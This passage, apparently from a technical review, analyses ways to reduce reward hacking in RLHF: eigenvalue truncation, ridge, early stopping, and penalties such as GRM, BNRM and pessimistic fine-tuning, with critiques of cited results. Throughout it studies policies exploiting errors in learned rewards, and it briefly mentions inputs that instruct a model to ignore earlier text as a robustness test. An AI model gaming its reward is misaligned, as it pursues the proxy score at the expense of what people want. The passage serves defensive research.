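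Held-out accuracy gives little guidance on where to set the cut-off because errors on weak directions hardly change it, as in the worked example. It will stay nearly flat over a long range of cut-offs. A developer can still pick the smallest $k$ whose accuracy is within sampling error of the best, but that choice reflects a preference for simple models, not evidence that the dropped directions were harmful.

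A third rule uses the standard errors. Keeping a direction costs a squared error of about $4/(n\lambda_j)$ on its weight, and dropping it costs the square of the true weight. If true weights are typically of size $\tau$, the two costs are equal at

$$\lambda = \frac{4}{n\tau^2}.$$

With 10,000 comparisons and $\tau = 1$, this is 0.0004, the same as the eigenvalue of the weak direction in the example. The cut-off falls as data accumulate, as it should, but someone has to supply $\tau$.

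None of these rules depends on where the policy will move. A rule that did would drop a direction when $(4/n)(m_j/\lambda_j)$, the variance of the score error after optimisation, exceeds some tolerance. Unlike a cut-off on the eigenvalue alone, this rule does not depend on the scale of the features. But $m_j$ comes from an optimised policy, so a developer would have to train one policy to measure it, truncate, and then train a second policy, which might move differently.

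*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives a different reason for keeping fewer dimensions. When many people's preferences are pooled, they can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. No set of scores for A, B and C fits all three comparisons. Features that map A and C to the same vector hide part of the cycle, which finer features expose. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss into a part from lost distinctions, which finer features reduce, and a part from inconsistent preferences, which finer features tend to increase. In experiments that included three real preference datasets, the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, which differed between datasets.

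This is weak support for truncation. A reward function can ignore an added feature, so with unlimited data and perfect fitting, an extra feature cannot raise the total loss. In the three-response cycle, the coarse and fine features give the same total loss. An upturn at high dimensions must therefore come at least partly from how the rewards were fitted. The upturn is also in the loss on ordinary comparisons, which gives little information about reward after optimisation.

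### Ridge regression and early stopping as filters

Ridge regression adds a charge on the squared length of the reward head. If one expects each weight to be normally distributed around zero with variance $\tau^2$ before seeing any data, the right amount to minimise is

$$L(w) + \frac{1}{2n\tau^2}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

Near its minimum, the loss $L$ rises along direction $j$ like $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{\lambda_j}{4}(w_j - \hat w_j)^2$, taking $p(1-p)$ as 1/4. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

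$$w_j^{\text{ridge}} = \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j + \rho}\,\hat w_j, \qquad \rho = \frac{4}{n\tau^2}.$$

The fraction in front of $\hat w_j$ is called a filter factor. It is close to 1 for large eigenvalues, close to 0 for small ones, and 1/2 at $\lambda_j = \rho$, which is also the break-even point for truncation. Truncation's filter factor jumps from 0 to 1 at the cut-off.

Early stopping means ending training before the loss reaches its minimum. Gradient descent that starts at zero and takes $t$ steps of size $\eta$ has covered a fraction

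$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{\eta\lambda_j}{4}\Big)^t \approx 1 - e^{-\eta t\lambda_j/4}$$

of the way to $\hat w_j$. This is a third filter on the same eigenvalues, with the number of steps in the role of the penalty. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, match the two by setting training time equal to the inverse of the ridge penalty, which here means $\eta t/4 = 1/\rho$.

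| Eigenvalue divided by $\rho$ | Truncation at $\rho$ | Ridge | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Early stopping shrinks weak directions about as much as ridge regression does and leaves strong ones almost unchanged. The two methods belong to one family. *Dimension-free spectral laws and the risk of spectral filters* (2026) notes that repeatedly fitting ridge regressions, each to the residuals left by the previous rounds, gives the same combined filter as early stopping when there are many rounds and the penalty in each is suitably large. Short training leaves weak weights near their initial values, so early stopping shrinks them only if the reward head starts at zero.

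For squared loss, the choice of filter makes only a limited difference. Ali and colleagues proved that, with no assumptions about the features, the expected squared error of early stopping in the weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge at the matched time. They also cite a 2013 result by Dhillon and others that truncation has at most four times the error of ridge when the cut-off equals the ridge penalty. The factor is four because ridge multiplies the weight by at least 1/2 in every direction that truncation keeps, so it has at least a quarter of truncation's variance there. In every direction that truncation drops, ridge removes at least half of the true weight, so it has at least a quarter of truncation's squared bias.

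These bounds are of limited use for reward hacking, because they take no account of a policy that moves towards the errors.

Reward models use a logistic loss, for which the filter formulas are only approximate. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues studied logistic regression with more features than data points, where the weights grow without limit unless training stops, in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025). They proved that with a well-chosen stopping time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as data accumulate, whenever the logistic model is correct. Without stopping, the excess loss goes to infinity. In a simulation with 2,000 features, of which only the first 100 were relevant, and 1,000 data points, both the excess loss and the excess classification error were small at a suitable stopping time and grew as training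 went on to fit every label.

Wu and colleagues also compared early stopping with ridge for this loss. With a suitable pairing of stopping times and penalties, the ratio of the two weight vectors' lengths stays between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. The match is much looser than for squared loss, and in the worst case the distance between the two solutions grows without limit. The stopping time in their theorems depends on the true weights, so in practice one would have to tune it on held-out data. Held-out loss can reveal weights that have grown far too large overall, but it barely changes when the error is in a single weak direction.

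### What each method does to the false reward

In the two-direction example, a policy that moves 3 units along the weak direction collects 3 points of false reward. Truncation removes all 3. Ridge with a prior variance of 1 has $\rho = 0.0004$, so it halves the weight on that direction and leaves 1.5 points. Early stopping at the matched time, 10,000 steps with $\eta = 1$, leaves 1.9 points. The strong direction keeps more than 99.9% of its weight under all three methods.

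Shrinkage does better than this if the policy responds to the new weight. In the earlier case where the KL penalty allowed a shift of 3 units, the shift was proportional to the fitted weight. Halving the weight therefore also halves the shift, and the false reward drops from 3 points to 0.75.

Now suppose the true weight on the weak direction is 1. The same 3-unit move raises the true reward by 3 points. Truncation discards all of this gain, while ridge again keeps half.

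Which error is more likely depends on how true weights are distributed over the weak directions. If they are normal with variance 1, a fitted weight of 1 with a standard error of 1 implies an average true weight of 0.5, so the 1.5 points that ridge leaves in place are correct on average. Suppose instead that nine in ten weak directions have a true weight of zero and the rest have large ones, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so that the overall variance is still 1. The same fitted weight then implies an average true weight of only about 0.05, and a 3-unit move adds an average of 0.14 points rather than 1.5. In this case, truncation is close to optimal. The comparisons contain little information about which case holds.

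### Rare but important features

The main objection to truncation is that an eigenvalue measures how much compared responses differ along a direction, not how much people care about it. Suppose that a few responses in 100,000 recommend a lethal dose of a medicine. People would object strongly, so the true weight is large and negative, but the trait is so rare that its eigenvalue is tiny. Truncation sets the weight to zero, so if the policy drifts towards such responses for some other reason, the score won't penalise them. Truncation therefore doesn't replace a penalty for uncertainty, which would lower the score of any response far along an uncertain direction.

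One reply is that the untruncated reward head is not much more reliable. In the example, a weight whose true value is 1 has a standard error of 1, so the fitted value has the wrong sign 16% of the time. This is a fair defence of truncation as a way to estimate the weight, but it does not resolve the concern about the dangerous response.

A better approach is to use the spectrum to choose which comparisons labellers make. The hundred targeted comparisons described earlier raise the eigenvalue of the weak direction from 0.0004 to about 0.01, so ridge with the same prior then keeps 96% of the fitted weight. This works only if somebody can produce responses with the trait and recognise that it matters.

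One could also use the labels to choose which directions to keep. The theorems of Wu and colleagues rank directions by $\lambda_j w_j^2$, the eigenvalue times the squared true weight, so a large weight can compensate for a small eigenvalue. The compensation is small, though. In the example with a true weight of 1, the weak direction scores 0.0004 and the strong one 1. This score measures how much a direction contributes to predictions on ordinary pairs, but for a policy that moves 3 units the relevant quantity would be $m_j w_j^2 = 9$. The true weights are also unknown, and using the fitted ones can cause selection errors. Among 1,000 weak directions with no real effect, about 46 will have fitted weights more than two standard errors from zero, and a rule that keeps only those would retain the largest false weights.

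Finally, a ridge penalty can shrink weights towards values other than zero. If a developer already believes that dangerous medical advice is bad, the penalty can pull its weight towards a negative value, perhaps one taken from an earlier reward model. Where the data poorly constrain the weight, it will then mostly reflect the developer's judgement, which may be more reliable than either the data or a default of zero.

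### Principal components of preference differences

No published experiment appears to have truncated a language reward model by the eigenvalues of its comparisons and then optimised a policy against it. The nearest experiment on the spectrum itself is in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025), by Luo, Yang and colleagues. They ran two existing reward models on about 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and some by GPT models, and applied PCA to the differences between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses. They used each eigenvector as a separate reward head and called the collection Decomposed Reward Models. The 2-billion-parameter model has 2,048 such directions, and the 8-billion-parameter model has 4,096.

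The first eigenvector alone was about as accurate as a trained reward head. On RewardBench, which tests chat quality, safety and reasoning, it scored 73.5% with the smaller model and 86.9% with the larger, compared with 73.3% and 86.2% for the trained head. On a second benchmark, about users' particular tastes, it scored higher than the trained head with the smaller model and slightly lower with the larger.

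Luo and colleagues explain this with a derivation in which the best reward head is approximately an eigenvector of the covariance. The derivation fails because of a sign. It approximates $1-\sigma(z)$ as $\tfrac12 + cz$ for small $z$, where $c = -\tfrac14$, and this makes the eigenvalue in the final equation negative. A covariance matrix cannot have a negative eigenvalue, so the only solution is a reward head of zero. The comparison covariance also stays the same if every label is reversed, so it cannot be used by itself to tell what people prefer. A more likely explanation is that both feature extractors were already reward models, and their earlier training had made responses vary most along the direction that separates good from bad.

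Later directions carried information that the first one lacked. With the smaller model, the tenth eigenvector picked the preferred response in 96.4% of comparisons about humour, against 69.0% for the trained head, and the 33rd was the best on reasoning, with 82.1% against 75.9%. Among the first 100 directions, most of those with high scores came before the 40th. Choosing the best of 100 heads on the test data inflates its score. In a category of about 85 examples, the best of 100 heads that guessed at random would reach around 65%, so the humour result is far beyond chance, but smaller differences may be due to chance.

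Combining directions helped more. When Luo and colleagues used five examples of a given taste to weight 100 directions, accuracy on the second benchmark rose from 71.4% with the trained head to 90.0%. But 100 random directions weighted the same way reached 84.8%, so more than two-thirds of the gain came from adapting to the examples rather than from the choice of eigenvectors.

Accuracy stopped improving beyond about 100 directions, and with only three examples, using fewer directions could be better. Both findings fit the case for truncation. They do not show that a policy would exploit the remaining directions or that those directions are noise, and Luo and colleagues leave the second question open. A direction that matters for only one response in 100,000 would have no visible effect on these benchmarks.

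### Choosing directions by their labels

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRM*, did train policies with a reward model restricted to a few directions, but they chose the directions by a different rule. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a language model's hidden states as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. For each dictionary direction, they measured how often it was active in preferred and in rejected responses. They kept the 128 directions most skewed towards preferred responses and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones, then trained a small network to score a hidden state from its components along these 256 directions.

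The relevant comparison is with a reward model that used the full hidden state. Both reward models used Gemma-2-9B-it, an open language model from Google. In each of five rounds, the policy generated pairs of responses, the reward model filtered out pairs in which it scored the expected winner below the other response, and the policy trained on the remaining pairs with DPO.

| | Full hidden state | 256 chosen directions | No reward model |
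|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy, general safety | 94.7% | 94.4% | |
| Reward model accuracy, adversarial prompts | 90.3% | 90.2% | |
| Reward model accuracy, truthfulness | 93.6% | 93.6% | |
| Policy score, general safety | 78.7% | 79.9% | 78.1% |
| Policy score, adversarial prompts | 59.5% | 60.4% | 58.9% |
| Policy score, truthfulness | 64.9% | 65.2% | 62.0% |

The restricted reward model was no more accurate, yet it produced a slightly better policy on all three tests. The argument for truncation predicts this, since errors along unneeded directions should hardly affect accuracy but should harm the policy trained later. However, the evidence is weak. The policies differ by only 0.3 to 1.2 points, while the sampling error of a single safety score on about 1,000 test pairs is 1.3 to 1.6 points. The reward model only filtered training pairs, so the policy never searched for high-scoring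 responses and had little opportunity for reward hacking.

Liu and colleagues attribute the better policies to robustness. Generated and training responses had higher cosine similarity in the 256 dimensions than in the full hidden state. But cosine similarity can be high because all the vectors share a large common component, so this doesn't show that the policy moved less relative to the variation in the data.

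In a control with 256 random directions, reward model accuracy was 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7% on the three tasks, only about 1.5 to 3 points lower than with the chosen directions. Much of the information the reward model uses therefore survives an arbitrary reduction in dimension. Liu and colleagues did not train policies with the random version, so it is unclear whether the better policies came from choosing good directions or from having fewer of them.

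Their rule also doesn't protect rare features. A direction that is active in one response in 1,000 can differ in frequency between preferred and rejected responses by at most about 0.002, so hundreds of common directions will rank above it, however much people care about it. *HARVE* also uses labels to select directions, but it removes those that distinguish responses known to have fooled the reward model.

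Another option is to restrict the policy instead of the reward head. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) took the main directions of parameter change from a clean training run and projected later gradients onto them. On mathematical reasoning, the model began exploiting shortcuts later and better preserved its task performance. This suggests that limiting directions can help under real optimisation pressure, but the method doesn't correct the errors in the reward and needs a clean run to start from.

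### Does a better reward model have fewer strong directions?

Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, found that a good reward model for image editing spread its variation across many directions, which one might not expect if weak directions were mostly noise. They trained one version only to rank edited images and another to both rank them and predict critiques that GPT-5 had written for 200,000 samples. At test time both versions output just a score.

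They summarised each spectrum by its effective rank. If $q_i$ is the share of singular value $i$ in the sum of all singular values, then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big).$$

The effective rank is $k$ for $k$ equal singular values, and 1.1 for the two-direction example, whose singular values are in the ratio 1 to 0.02. The ranking-only model had an effective rank of 46.86, and the model trained with critiques had 91.77. The critique-trained model was also more accurate on a benchmark of image edits, 85.1% against 79.2%. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an image editor against each model. The editor's score on one editing benchmark rose by 1.00 with the critique-trained model and by 0.82 with the ranking-only model. On another benchmark the gains were 0.50 and 0.23. A third model, trained with plain captions instead of critiques, fell between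 the two on all these measures.

So a long spectrum need not be a fault, and a rule that always kept 50 directions would have cut more from the better model. This is not direct evidence against truncation, because the spectrum describes hidden states for single edits, not differences between compared edits. The critiques may also have improved the scores and lengthened the spectrum separately. But the result fits a simple explanation, that the additional training made weak directions strong and useful. By contrast, *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025), which studies hidden states during reasoning, treats a higher effective rank as a sign of noisy features. Effective rank measures how evenly the variation is spread, so it cannot show whether the variation is useful.

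The theory of Higuchi and colleagues shows how training can make a network's features vary strongly along the direction that determines the reward. The inputs to their two-layer network vary equally in all $d$ directions, so this direction cannot be identified from the input spectrum. The features vary strongly along it once the first layer has learned it. The first stage of training weights each sample by $e^{y/\beta_1}$, where $y$ is its noisy reward. This stage succeeds for any fixed $\beta_1$ above a threshold that does not grow with $d$. If $\beta_1$ were too small, a few misleading samples with high rewards would dominate before the network had found the direction.

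In the second stage, Higuchi and colleagues fit the output weights by ridge regression with sample weights $e^{y/\beta_2}$, where $\beta_2$ is the KL penalty of the final policy. The weighting changes which directions are weakly determined. A feature that varies only among high-scoring responses has a small eigenvalue in the raw data and a larger one in the weighted data, so ridge shrinks it less. The weighted data are closer to what the policy will produce, but they give less precise estimates. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, weighting 10,000 samples with $\beta_2 = 0.5$ would leave about as much information as 180 unweighted ones. A lower $\beta_2$ allows stronger optimisation of the policy but makes the reward more difficult to learn, so the theory supports only a limited range of values. The range is narrower when the weights come from an imperfect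 proxy reward instead of the observed one.

In this theory, every sample contains information about the relevant direction. But a trait that appears in one response in 45,000 gives the first layer almost nothing to learn from, so feature learning is not guaranteed to give its direction a large eigenvalue.

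## Penalties added to reward model training

Truncation and ridge regression change only the reward head. A penalty added to the training loss can also change the layers below it, and therefore the features as well as their weights. The best-known penalties do not use the eigenvalues of the comparison covariance, but some act mainly on directions that the data weakly determines, while others constrain the whole model.

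### What a change of scale can and cannot do

Many penalties make all rewards smaller, and this alone can look like protection against reward hacking. If a penalty multiplies every reward by the same positive constant, best-of-N picks the same response as before, because the order of the scores has not changed. With a KL penalty, however, the scaling changes the optimal policy. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) uses the same closed form for this policy as Beirami and colleagues, in which the reward appears only divided by $\beta$. Halving every reward therefore has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, and it weakens the influence of correct reward differences as much as that of incorrect ones.

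An experimenter can compare gold rewards at equal KL divergence, or tune $\beta$ separately for each reward model, to avoid mistaking this effect for a better reward model. Best-of-N avoids the problem because it depends only on how the reward model ranks responses. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty mostly avoids it too, because the reward scale no longer affects which policy is best, though it can affect how quickly training reaches that policy.

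### Keeping the features useful for writing text

A new reward head starts with random weights, and its early gradients can damage features that the language model learned from a much larger body of text. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) saw signs of this in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* when they trained on only 8,000 comparisons. On HHH-Alignment, which tests judgements about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, a reward model with frozen features scored 68.8% and a fully trained one scored 65.1%. With 400,000 comparisons, the model with frozen features scored 66.4% and the fully trained one scored 73.4%, so freezing the features does not always help.

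Their method, the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), keeps the language model's original output layer beside the reward head. Both read the same hidden states. The reward head learns from the comparisons, while the output layer continues to predict the text of the preferred responses:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L(r) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(b \log \pi_{\text{LM}}(y_w \mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{LM}}$ is the probability the output layer gives to the response, and the defaults are $\alpha = 0.01$ and $b = 0.1$. For a response of ordinary length, $\log \pi_{\text{LM}}$ is a large negative number, so the second term is almost exactly $\alpha b$ times the usual text-prediction loss.

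Yang and colleagues derived the penalty from an adversarial problem in which the reward model must fit the comparisons while giving a low value to the policy that is optimal under it. If rewards are measured relative to the average reward of the preferred responses, that value falls as the optimal policy gives those responses more probability. This leads to a text-prediction loss on the policy implied by the rewards. GRM instead applies the loss to a separate output layer, so the derivation motivates the method but does not guarantee that it works. A simpler variant that directly raised the rewards of preferred responses did little. Accuracy on RewardBench went from 68.2% to 69.8% with 400,000 comparisons and from 64.5% to 63.2% with 40,000.

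The penalty restrains the shared layers as a whole. It may help most with features that matter for writing but rarely differ between compared responses, because the comparisons do little to maintain them. However, it does not shrink the reward head's weights on those features, so a feature can remain intact after training while its weight stays near a random initial value.

As expected, the penalty helped more when comparisons were scarce. With Mistral-7B-Instruct as the base model and a linear reward head, GRM raised RewardBench accuracy from 68.2% to 78.3% with 40,000 comparisons, but only from 76.3% to 79.5% with 400,000.

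Yang and colleagues also tested GRM under optimisation. They trained proxy reward models on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model, then ran best-of-N with up to 405 samples. With the 7-billion-parameter proxies, GRM reached a gold score of about 1.5, against 0.5 for the ordinary reward model, whose gold score had begun to fall. When they ran PPO for one pass over the prompts with no KL penalty, the ordinary reward models' gold scores declined early while GRM's kept rising. A difference in reward scale cannot explain the best-of-N result and probably does not explain the PPO result.

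Part of the gain may come from a shared base model. The gold reward model and the larger proxies were all fine-tuned from Mistral-7B-Instruct, so preserving that model's original features could make a proxy agree with the gold model without making it better at measuring quality. A separate comparison reduces this concern. On 100 prompts, GPT-4o preferred the policy trained against GRM to the one trained against the ordinary reward model by 73% to 21% with Mistral proxies, and by 68% to 27% with proxies based on Google's Gemma 2B.

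The same experiments show that benchmark accuracy can be misleading. Label smoothing, which trains the reward model to assign each label a probability of 90% rather than 100%, raised the Mistral model's RewardBench accuracy from 68.2% to 72.1% with 40,000 comparisons. But the label-smoothed model's gold score dropped quickly as its proxy score rose under both best-of-N and PPO.

These results date from 2024, and GRM helps less with a newer base model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons with Gemma 2 2B. GRM raised HHH-Alignment accuracy from 84.2% to 85.5%, compared with a rise from 70.3% to 78.7% with the first Gemma. On RM-Bench, which pairs responses that differ subtly in content and deliberately in style, GRM built on the first Gemma scored 57.1% and the ordinary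 reward model 57.3%. These figures measure accuracy, so they do not contradict the earlier results under optimisation.

A ridge penalty on the whole network would work against GRM's aim. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) points out that ordinary weight decay assumes weights are centred on zero, which can make a pretrained model forget what it has learned. Shrinking the weights towards their pretrained values avoids this, as does applying the ridge penalty only to the new reward head.

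### Sparse, non-negative factors

Duan and colleagues changed the form of the reward itself. Their Bayesian Non-Negative Reward Model (BNRM) computes

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k \ge 0,\; \Phi_k \ge 0.$$

Each $\theta_k$ measures how strongly a response shows factor $k$, and $\Phi_k$ is the weight of that factor, shared by all responses. The network estimates a probability distribution for each quantity instead of a single number. Training maximises the probability of the observed choices minus $\eta$ times the KL divergence of these distributions from gamma priors, which favour values near zero. This is meant to make each response activate few factors and to give unreliable factors weights near zero.

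When the comparisons contain little information about $\Phi_k$, its distribution stays near the prior, so in principle BNRM shrinks weakly determined weights in particular, as ridge regression does. In practice the effect depends on the strength of each prior. Duan and colleagues recommend $\eta = 10^{-5}$. If training averages the loss over 40,000 comparisons, a full Bayesian calculation would give the prior on $\Phi$ a weight of 1/40,000, or $2.5\times10^{-5}$, so $\eta$ is of the right order for $\Phi$. But every response has its own $\theta$, so the prior on $\theta$ should have a weight of about 1 per response. At $10^{-5}$ it has almost no effect. The network can then make a $\theta_k$ large and its $\Phi_k$ small without changing any reward, which weakens the prior on $\Phi$ as well.

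Non-negativity also has a drawback, because no factor can subtract from the reward. The model can penalise a trait only by lowering the activation of other factors, so a dangerous recommendation can at most cancel the credit the response would otherwise have received.

BNRM improved accuracy substantially when the starting model was weak. With the first Gemma and 40,000 comparisons, it raised HHH-Alignment accuracy from 70.3% to 83.6%. InfoRM, which restricts how much information about a response reaches the reward head, did about as well at 83.9%. Adding GRM's penalty to BNRM lowered BNRM's accuracy to 82.4%, so combining the two penalties gave no further gain. BNRM raised RewardBench accuracy only from 93.1% to 93.6% when it started from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which was already a strong reward model.

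Duan and colleagues also looked at pairs from RM-Bench in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score was 0.49 for the ordinary reward model and 0.12 for BNRM. This suggests that sparsity reduced length bias without a penalty on length.

The evidence from optimisation is mixed. In a best-of-N test with the Gemma models, Duan and colleagues report that reward hacking occurred with the ordinary reward model as KL divergence grew, while BNRM stayed aligned with the gold reward. They also used PPO to train two 8-billion-parameter language models against the larger BNRM. They report average accuracy gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over the starting models on eight benchmarks, but the individual scores they list give average gains of only about 7.5 and 0.2 points.

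Most of the first gain comes from two benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 32.6% to 72.0% on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and from 66.5% to 83.3% on RACE, a reading test. PPO on general instructions is unlikely to have taught the model that many facts, so a change in answer format is a more plausible cause. The average gain over the other six benchmarks was 0.6 points. For the second language model, the policy trained against what appears to be the unmodified Skywork reward model averaged 62.8%, above BNRM's 62.3%.

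Human judges also preferred the BNRM-trained policy to the language model before PPO. Two experts compared 50 pairs of responses and on average chose the trained policy 51% of the time and the original model 31%, with the rest ties. This shows that training helped, but not that BNRM helped more than an ordinary reward model would have.

### Restraining the size of scores

Once a reward model ranks a pair correctly, it can lower the Bradley–Terry loss further by widening the gap between the scores. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, traced this growth in their reward models to the hidden states of paired responses, which moved further apart while the length of the reward head stayed near its initial value of 1. They argue that the uneven growth of hidden states is a main cause of poor generalisation, and they add a penalty,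 batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, that pulls scores towards zero.

Their formulas describe two different penalties. Write $m_i$ for the average of the two scores in pair $i$ and $d_i$ for the difference between them. The penalty they define is the square of the average score over a batch of training pairs. The gradient they give belongs instead to the average squared score:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_i m_i\Big)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_i \Big(m_i^2 + \frac{d_i^2}{4}\Big).$$

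The second penalty limits the margins $d_i$ directly. If the model ranks every pair correctly and could otherwise widen the margins without limit, a penalty weight of 0.01 stops them at about 3.9 and a weight of 0.001 at about 5.8. Averaged over random batches, the first penalty equals the squared overall mean of the scores plus the variance of the $m_i$ divided by the number of pairs in a batch. It therefore acts only on what the scores of the two responses in a pair have in common and does not affect the margins.

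For fixed features with mean zero and no correlation between directions, one can work out which weights the second penalty shrinks. Let $s_j^2$ be the average squared value of feature $j$ over the training responses, and $\gamma$ the weight of the penalty. With $p(1-p)$ taken as 1/4, the penalty multiplies the fitted weight by

$$\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j + 8\gamma s_j^2}.$$

If the two responses in each pair are independent samples from one model, $\lambda_j = 2s_j^2$ and the factor is $1/(1+4\gamma)$ in every direction. The penalty then only shrinks the reward's scale, by 4% when $\gamma = 0.01$, so it cannot change a best-of-N choice. In the two-direction example, it would leave 2.9 of the 3 points of false reward.

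The result changes when paired responses share a trait that varies between prompts. Suppose formality varies between prompts with a variance of 1, but the two responses to each prompt are almost equally formal, so that $\lambda_j = 0.0004$. The same penalty multiplies the weight on formality by 0.005. Penalising scores can therefore nearly remove a weakly determined weight if the training responses vary along that direction but the paired differences barely do. It gives no special protection along directions in which the training responses themselves hardly vary.

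Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model. The models trained with their penalty agreed best with the gold model on new prompts and on responses from new language models. Dividing the margin by the size of the two scores, a stricter way to control scale, did worse than the ordinary loss in every test, which is some evidence that large scores are not harmful in themselves.

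Hong and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against 3-billion-parameter reward models using RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with those of other samples for the same prompt. The gold reward levelled off in the second half of training with the ordinary reward model but continued to rise with the penalised one. They did not report the fall in gold reward that defines overoptimisation in either run. They plotted gold reward against training step rather than KL divergence, so a difference in scale may explain some of the gap.

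They measured the accuracy of 8-billion-parameter reward models on RM-Bench. The better response has the plainer style in the benchmark's hard pairs and the more elaborate style in its easy pairs.

| Penalty weight | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
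| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

Overall accuracy did not improve. The reward model seems to have relied less on style, which raised accuracy on hard pairs and lowered it on easy ones. This trade may still be worthwhile, because Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy on hard pairs was the best predictor of the trained policy's performance, while accuracy on easy pairs barely predicted it.

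The penalty had a clearer effect on response length than on win rate. A policy trained against the reward model with a penalty weight of 0.001 wrote responses with an average length of 1,337, compared with 2,180 for a policy trained against the ordinary reward model. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 to compare responses and adjusts for length, was 9.02% against 8.41%. Hong and colleagues describe this as a 7% gain, which is a relative figure. The absolute difference is 0.6 percentage points, smaller than the sampling error of about one point on the benchmark's 805 prompts.

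*BaseReward* (2025), which develops reward models for images and text, tested a related penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. This penalty constrains $m_i$ but not $d_i$. The paper tested weights from 0 to 0.1 and left the penalty out of its default training.

### Making paraphrases score alike

Developers can also choose which variation a penalty targets. *reWordBench* (2025) trains a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. In a linear reward model, the feature difference between the two acts like an extra comparison whose correct reward difference is zero. If ordinary comparisons hardly vary along that direction, the penalty supplies the missing information and pulls the weight on that direction towards zero. The penalty can't help with features that paraphrasing leaves unchanged, such as whether a medical claim is true.

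The penalty also made scores more robust to changes unlike paraphrasing, such as added instructions to ignore earlier text. On RewardBench's difficult chat questions, it cut the accuracy lost on transformed inputs by about half. It did not bring a similar improvement on safety questions, which the training data did not explicitly cover. When *reWordBench* used the reward models to align a language model, a judge model rated the outputs obtained with the penalty better in up to 59% of cases. This result is evidence that the penalty improves outputs after selection or training, but it does not show whether the advantage lasts as optimisation becomes stronger.

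### Training against the policy's best samples

Instead of choosing variations in advance, one can let the current reward model reveal what it overrates. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do this with pessimistic reward fine-tuning, or PET. They start from an ordinary reward model and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,\hat{y}_r)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big] + \kappa\,n\,L(r),$$

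where $\hat{y}_r$ is the response that $r$ itself ranks highest among $N$ samples, $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a response from a reference policy, $n$ is the number of comparisons, and $\kappa$ controls how strongly the reward model must continue to fit them. At each step PET samples responses, picks the current favourite, lowers its score relative to the reference response, and checks the change against a batch of comparisons.

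Adversarial training of this kind is often unstable because the policy has to keep learning while its reward changes. Best-of-N avoids this problem because its selection updates as soon as the reward model does, and it always picks the sample with the highest score under the current reward.

The balance between the two parts of the loss varies by direction. Changing a weight raises the loss on the comparisons substantially when they determine it well but only slightly when they determine it weakly, so PET lowers weakly determined weights that the favoured responses rely on. When features are normally distributed and the reference policy also generates the samples, the first two terms of the loss sum to a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards across samples. The constant is about 1.54 for $N = 10$.

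In the earlier case, the comparisons came from another model and hardly varied along the weak direction, while the policy's own responses had a variance of 1 there. With $N = 10$ and $\kappa = 1$, PET reduces the fitted weak weight from 1 to about 0.34 and the strong weight by less than 0.1%. A move of 3 units along the weak direction then gains about 1 point of false reward instead of 3. PET therefore acts mainly on weakly determined directions, provided the sampled responses vary along them. If the true weight were 1, the same reduction would remove about two-thirds of a real gain.

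If the comparisons are samples from the starting policy, PET shrinks both weights by the same 0.04% and leaves the ranking unchanged. A policy that later moved 3 units along the weak direction would still receive almost all 3 points of false reward. Sampling from the starting policy cannot reveal errors that only a much more heavily optimised policy would reach. Xu and colleagues' theoretical guarantee is similarly limited. They show that best-of-N with the pessimistic reward does about as well as best-of-N with any other reward whose selected responses the comparisons cover, so this result does not extend to a policy trained freely with PPO.

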